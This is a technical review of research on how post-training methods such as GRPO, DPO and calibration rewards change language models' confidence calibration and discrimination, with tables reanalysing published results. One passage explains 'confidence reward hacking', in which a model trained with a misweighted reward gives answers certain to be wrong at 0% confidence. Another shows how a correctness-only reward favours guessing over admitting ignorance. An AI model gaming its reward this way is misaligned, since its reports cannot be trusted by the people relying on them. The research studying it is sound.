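Luo and colleagues provide the strongest recent evidence that training changes the scale of a model's confidence. Fitting one temperature per model on labeled questions lowered the expected calibration error on MMLU from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 23.8% to 5.2% for Gemma-3-27B. A temperature chosen without labels, by comparison with the base model, did almost as well.

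Llama's corrected confidence seems to separate some right answers from wrong ones, which a low ECE alone would not show. Its Brier score after correction was 0.441, apparently summed over the four options. Llama was 69% accurate in the comparison of six pairs. At that accuracy, giving every chosen answer 69% and dividing the rest equally among the other options would produce a worse score, 0.49.

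Luo and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama layer by layer. When both versions chose the same option, their intermediate predictions were similar, but the chat model was more confident by the last layer. Luo and colleagues call this confidence drift, and it is consistent with a change in the scale of confidence. When the two versions chose different options, their predictions diverged sharply at a middle layer, a pattern the paper calls process drift. A chat model's AUROC can therefore differ from the base model's partly because the two models' confidence scores are for different answers.

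A single temperature isn't always enough. Xiao and colleagues found that it left an ECE of 6% to 11% in all four models they tested, and Xie, Chen and colleagues found that it barely helped Llama-2-7b-Chat. Xiao and colleagues mixed three question sets, so part of the remaining error may come from differences in scale between the sets. An evaluator who knows which set a question belongs to could correct that part.

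The six pairs of base and chat models allow one more check, because their publication includes both ECE and Brier scores. The text describes scoring all four options, but the published numbers don't fit that. Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416 in the chat format. With four options whose probabilities total 100% and an accuracy of 58%, the pooled score couldn't exceed about 0.32. The scores do fit if they cover only the chosen answer, and the bound from ECE and the Brier score then gives a minimum resolution for each model:

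| Model | ECE, base | ECE, chat | Minimum resolution, base | Minimum resolution, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.041 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.072 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.057 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

The lower bound on resolution fell in every pair, but resolution itself may not have fallen. Suppose Gemma 3 4B gave 99.99% confidence to every right answer and 99.9% to every wrong one. Its ECE and Brier score would both be about 0.418, close to the published values, and its AUROC would be 1. If it gave 99.95% to every answer, its ECE and Brier score would barely change, but its AUROC would be 0.5. The bound shows that the Llama chat models' confidence still carries some information, but it doesn't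 show whether post-training removed any. For the Gemma models, the bound is close to zero.

The most direct evidence on token probabilities is Cacioli's comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. After tuning, confidence removed about an eighth less of the uncertainty about correctness. But this is only one pair of models, and they also differ in which questions they get right. Even if tuning did make token probabilities less informative about correctness, the model's activations might still contain the information. An evaluator could test this by training probes on both versions' activations and comparing the probes' AUROCs on questions that both versions answer the same way.

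## What reinforcement learning and confidence training change

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) rewards a model only for being right. We know more about how RLVR affects confidence than about how preference training does, because several studies report AUROC before and after RLVR. Some newer methods add a reward for accurate confidence. If this training quickly makes a model's stated confidence more accurate on topics the training didn't cover, the model probably already had some of the information it needed to judge its answers.

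### A reward that ignores doubt

If a correct answer is rewarded with 1 and anything else with 0, an attempt with chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$ whatever confidence the model states, so writing 95% gets the same reward as writing 60%. "I don't know" gets 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

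The reward also distorts token probabilities and sampling agreement. Suppose a model can't distinguish between many similar questions, on which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If it gives answer A with probability $\pi$, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,\pi + 0.4\,(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\pi$$

This is highest at $\pi = 1$, whereas the log score used in pretraining is best at $\pi = 0.6$. A fully trained model would always give answer A, with 100% token-probability confidence and perfect agreement between samples, but would be right 60% of the time.

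In that limit, questions with a 60% chance and questions with a 90% chance both end up at 100%, which is a many-to-one map. Before the limit, the order can survive. If answer A is right with chance $p$, the reward pushes the log odds of giving it at a rate proportional to

$$(2p-1)\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

If all questions start from the same $\pi$, those with a higher $p$ move faster and stay ahead. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so it may not keep this order.

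### Compression with and without a change of order

The most common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of attempts at each question, then makes those that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on the AIME 2024 competition. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

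The variance could have shrunk without the model losing information. Multiplying the odds of being right by 6.7 turns the old mean of 88% into 98%. It also turns 80% and 96%, which are about one standard deviation from the old mean, into 96.4% and 99.4%. This monotone distortion would shrink the variance to roughly 0.0002, even less than in the actual run, while keeping the answers in the same order of confidence.

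AUROC is a better guide than ECE. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the average AUROC of token-probability confidence fell from 0.776 to 0.749. (The published starting average is 0.796, but the five separate values average 0.776.) This change could be chance, because AUROC fell on four sets but rose on one, and the two AIME sets have only 30 problems each. The AUROC of stated confidence fell on all five sets, from an average of 0.609 to 0.532. The ECE of token-probability confidence improved from 0.311 to 0.248, largely because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%.

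Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, found the same loss in two Cohere models. After training with a correctness reward alone, the AUROC of stated confidence on mathematics fell from 0.644 to 0.502 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.609 to 0.528 for the 30-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's ECE barely changed, from 0.208 to 0.211. Its accuracy was 78.9%, so its ECE matched its error rate of 21.1%, which implies that it stated 100% confidence in nearly every answer.

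The correctness reward doesn't favor any particular stated number, so one possible cause of this collapse is random drift. A right answer reinforces whatever number the model wrote with it, and a wrong answer makes that number less likely. These effects cancel on average, but over a limited number of training steps, the numbers that are already common may replace the rest.

Token probabilities can stay informative under much stronger compression than stated confidence can, because they have more digits. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and divided its answers to yes-or-no questions into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the ten groups, average confidence rounded to 1.000, yet accuracy rose from 72% in the lowest of these to 99% in the highest. The AUROC for all ten groups was 0.819. A model limited to whole percentages would give 100%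 for almost all of these answers, so the same distortion can be monotone for token probabilities but many-to-one for stated confidence.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make models more confident. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared two DeepSeek models on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason with reinforcement learning, left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, as expected when training rewards guessing. On questions that both answered, R1 had an accuracy of 34.6% and an ECE of 0.317, while V3 had an accuracy of 27.5% and an ECE of 0.496. If both models were overconfident at every level, average confidence was about 66% for R1 and 77% for V3, so R1 was less confident. R1's training also included supervised stages, which may have caused the difference, and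 the comparison doesn't include AUROC.

### Supervised tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao also compared three training methods on the same tasks. For questions with fixed options, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all options. For open questions, they used a form of P(True) with the options "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over seven sets of questions.

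| Training added to Qwen3-4B | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.163 | 78.2% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.879 | 0.034 | 82.0% |
| GRPO | 0.809 | 0.135 | 80.6% |
| DPO | 0.785 | 0.117 | 81.3% |

Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable, but their results support this only for AUROC under DPO. GRPO left AUROC unchanged, and both methods lowered ECE. The developer had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the experiment can't show what a first round of GRPO does.

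DPO's lower average comes from one set, school arithmetic, where its AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Its average over the other six sets barely changed, from 0.812 before training to 0.811 after. For arithmetic, the researchers used an empty reply as the rejected answer in every pair, which can't teach a model to tell a right solution from a wrong one.

The gain from supervised tuning is large, but it doesn't show that the model already had the information. The training data included 5,000 examples per task from the same benchmarks, with labeled right and wrong solutions to judge. The model could have learned from these examples which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

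### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Training can make confidence more useful at one point in a response and less useful at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, one with GRPO, and one with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a larger model's token probabilities.

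One study used a confidence score that is higher when the next-token probabilities are concentrated on fewer tokens. The score can rank answers, but it must be converted to a probability before it can be calibrated. The researchers measured it before the model began reasoning and tested whether it predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote over many attempts. They also measured it after reasoning, kept only the most confident 10% of attempts at each problem, and took the majority vote among those.

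| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all attempts | Accuracy, vote of most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before it reasons, the GRPO version is usually less confident on the problems it goes on to solve than on those it fails, which gives an AUROC of 0.320. As with model C, an evaluator who knew this could reverse the order and get 0.680, the best value of the four, although Li and colleagues conclude that this version is the worst at estimating difficulty before reasoning. On the largest test set, with 500 problems, the AUROC was 0.255, too far below 0.5 to be chance.

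After reasoning, only the GRPO version benefited clearly from the confidence filter. The average 5.4-point gain is uncertain because it depends heavily on an 11.4-point gain on AIME 2025, which amounts to three or four problems. In the distilled version, wrong attempts became more confident than right ones late in the solution, so the filter kept the wrong attempts more often.

Supervised tuning was most useful during reasoning. When Li and colleagues stopped the supervised-tuned model's attempts as soon as confidence dropped too low, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9% with 30% of the tokens. Confidence read during or after reasoning has to distinguish between attempts at the same problem, while confidence read before reasoning has to distinguish between different problems.

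### A reward for honest confidence

The simplest way to make doubt pay is to add a scoring rule to the reward. Damani and colleagues did this in 2025 with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the model states a confidence $c$ with its answer and receives

$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is the correctness label. For an answer with chance $p$ of being right, the expected Brier penalty is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

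$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when the model states $c = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so honesty is optimal. The remaining term, $p^2$, rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The second property depends on how the reward terms are weighted. If the Brier term counted double, an honest model's expected reward would be $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 50%. The model could do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong with 0% confidence, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They found that it can arise selectively on practical datasets, and they give methods for constructing rewards that resist it.

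Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding correctness and calibration together makes the two goals interfere with each other. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its confidence rises with correctness, a small step toward higher accuracy also worsens calibration. Their method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the solution tokens and the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the model's confidence.

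The confidence reward in DCPO is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the group's success rate and the attempt's own correctness. This is not a proper scoring rule. With equal weights and a success rate of 70%, the target is 85% for a right attempt and 35% for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its attempt is right gets the highest average reward by stating 85%, because that target is more common.

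Even so, DCPO worked well. The ECE of stated confidence across the five sets was 0.128, compared with 0.372 after plain GRPO, and its AUROC on AIME 2025 was 0.951, compared with 0.568. Hathidara also found that the form of the reward mattered little for discrimination. In training on recorded attempts at the simulated store WebShop, six confidence rewards, including absolute error, gave AUROCs from 0.820 to 0.882, compared with 0.559 for a task reward alone.

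### Do these methods raise AUROC or only lower ECE?

A scoring-rule reward can fall short of its optimum because a model learns only from the numbers it actually writes. Wang and colleagues found that three reasoning models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing number $i$, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average expected reward, the push on that number's logit is

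$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If the model writes a confidence number only 1% of the time, training raises that number's probability only slightly, even if it would be the best choice. In an RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during training while AUROC didn't rise, although the finished model had a higher AUROC than the original on the test sets.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. For each of 50 attempts at a question, the target confidence is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the attempt's correctness. The training set has the same number of examples for each target value, so that the model gets used to writing low numbers.

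Finlay and colleagues compared several methods under the same conditions. Their own method, CALIBER, asks for confidence twice. Before reasoning, the target is the model's success rate on the question, and after the answer, the target is whether that answer is right. They trained only on mathematics problems and also tested on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. For the 30-billion-parameter model, some of the results were:

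| Training | Mathematics AUROC | Mathematics ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.609 | 0.137 | 0.597 | 0.298 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.528 | 0.162 | 0.509 | 0.418 |
| RLCR | 0.807 | 0.029 | 0.808 | 0.144 |
| Confidence stated only before reasoning (CoCA-lite) | 0.508 | 0.023 | 0.495 | 0.183 |
| CALIBER, confidence after the answer | 0.797 | 0.022 | 0.857 | 0.111 |

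RLCR and CALIBER improved both discrimination and calibration. CoCA-lite had nearly the same ECE on mathematics as CALIBER but an AUROC close to chance. It was right 82.8% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.143, about what it would have scored by stating 83% confidence in every answer.

The gains varied in size. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, CALIBER raised the larger model's AUROC from 0.626 to 0.731 but left the smaller model's at about 0.585. The mathematics results may be slightly inflated because Finlay and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best checkpoint, which they didn't do with the other sets.

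Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of general questions, most of them factual. AUROC was 0.657 for the original model, 0.694 after RLCR, and 0.713 after CalibSFT and RLCR. C3RL, one of the five methods they tested, lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.344 to 0.281, but AUROC also fell, from 0.719 to 0.684. So most of the recent methods improve discrimination, but a lower ECE doesn't guarantee better discrimination.

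### Confidence training as a test for hidden information

These results suggest a way to distinguish readout failure from ignorance without a probe. Training on mathematics can't teach a model who won a literary prize or which of its answers about history are wrong. If that training still makes the model better at distinguishing its right trivia answers from its wrong ones, the model probably already had usable information about those answers and learned to report it.

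The rise on TriviaQA from 0.597 to 0.857 fits this explanation. But 500 steps of reinforcement learning can also change how a model reasons, for example by making it check its work more often. Those checks could produce information the original model never had.

A method called ReDoubt better isolates the effect of confidence training. It takes a model that has finished RLVR and trains only its confidence, not its reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, accuracy on the eight general sets barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.7%, while AUROC rose from 0.642 to 0.699. The gain is modest, but a change in the answers is unlikely to explain it.

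A failed test is weak evidence of ignorance, because further training can still improve the model's confidence estimates. CalibSFT alone lowered the AUROC on general questions from 0.657 to 0.612, but reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems then raised it to 0.713.

The main objection to a positive result is that training can teach a model new cues. If long solutions are more often wrong in every subject, a model can learn this from mathematics and apply it to trivia. Anyone who can see the solution could use the same cue. The model's activations may have represented length before training, but training taught the model to connect length with error.

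Hathidara's agents show how strong such cues can be. The table compares the agents' trained confidence with a predictor that uses only the step number and output length. The last two columns give the AUROC of stated confidence after removing the part these two features predict.

| Environment | Trained confidence | Step and length only | Untrained, features removed | Trained, features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
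| ALFWorld | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.534 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.479 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.509 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, the simple predictor did better than the trained confidence. Training also added something the two features don't explain, though it could be another cue, such as the type of task. When Hathidara trained agents on live attempts in ALFWorld, no version met the preset criterion for telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

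### A shuffled-target control

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tests confidence training on Gemma 3 4B against a preregistered prediction. The model's stated confidence on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.554. A linear probe on its activations reached 0.805 in the main setup and 0.837 at the best of six positions, so there seemed to be a large readout failure for training to repair.

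The experiment sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set a confidence target based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Although the title refers to self-consistency, these targets count correct answers instead of matching ones, so they depend on the answer key.

The registered version failed. It trained only on the 1,107 questions where the model's most frequent answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model learned to write a high number every time. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

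A second version, which wasn't registered, used all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new TriviaQA questions rose to 0.774. The model almost always gave its confidence as either 5% or 95%, and its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%. Its confidence was still too extreme, but an evaluator could correct that by replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77%.

A control model trained on the same questions and answers, but with the confidence targets shuffled among them, had an AUROC of 0.501, which is about chance. Practice at writing varied confidence numbers therefore can't explain the improvement, which must depend on the link between questions and targets.

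The control doesn't show whether the model learned to report information it already had or learned new cues, because shuffling the targets prevents both. The model could have learned from the real targets which kinds of trivia question it tends to get wrong, and this could help on the test questions because they came from the same collection. The same objection applies to the probe, which was trained on the same 2,000 questions.

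A test on a different subject could help, but the one in this study, on MMLU, is hard to interpret. AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, or about two standard errors, but accuracy also rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, so the two AUROCs describe quite different sets of answers. The study doesn't establish why accuracy rose, though a change in reply format is one possibility. The model with shuffled targets gave a readable answer to only 66 of the 498 questions, too few for a useful comparison.

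Two changes would make the test more informative. One, suggested in the study, is to train the model to repeat its original answer word for word and then add a confidence value, which would keep the answers fixed. The other is to shuffle the targets only among questions with the same subject and similar length. A model trained on the shuffled targets could still learn that some subjects are harder for it, so any further advantage of the real targets would have to come from differences between individual questions.
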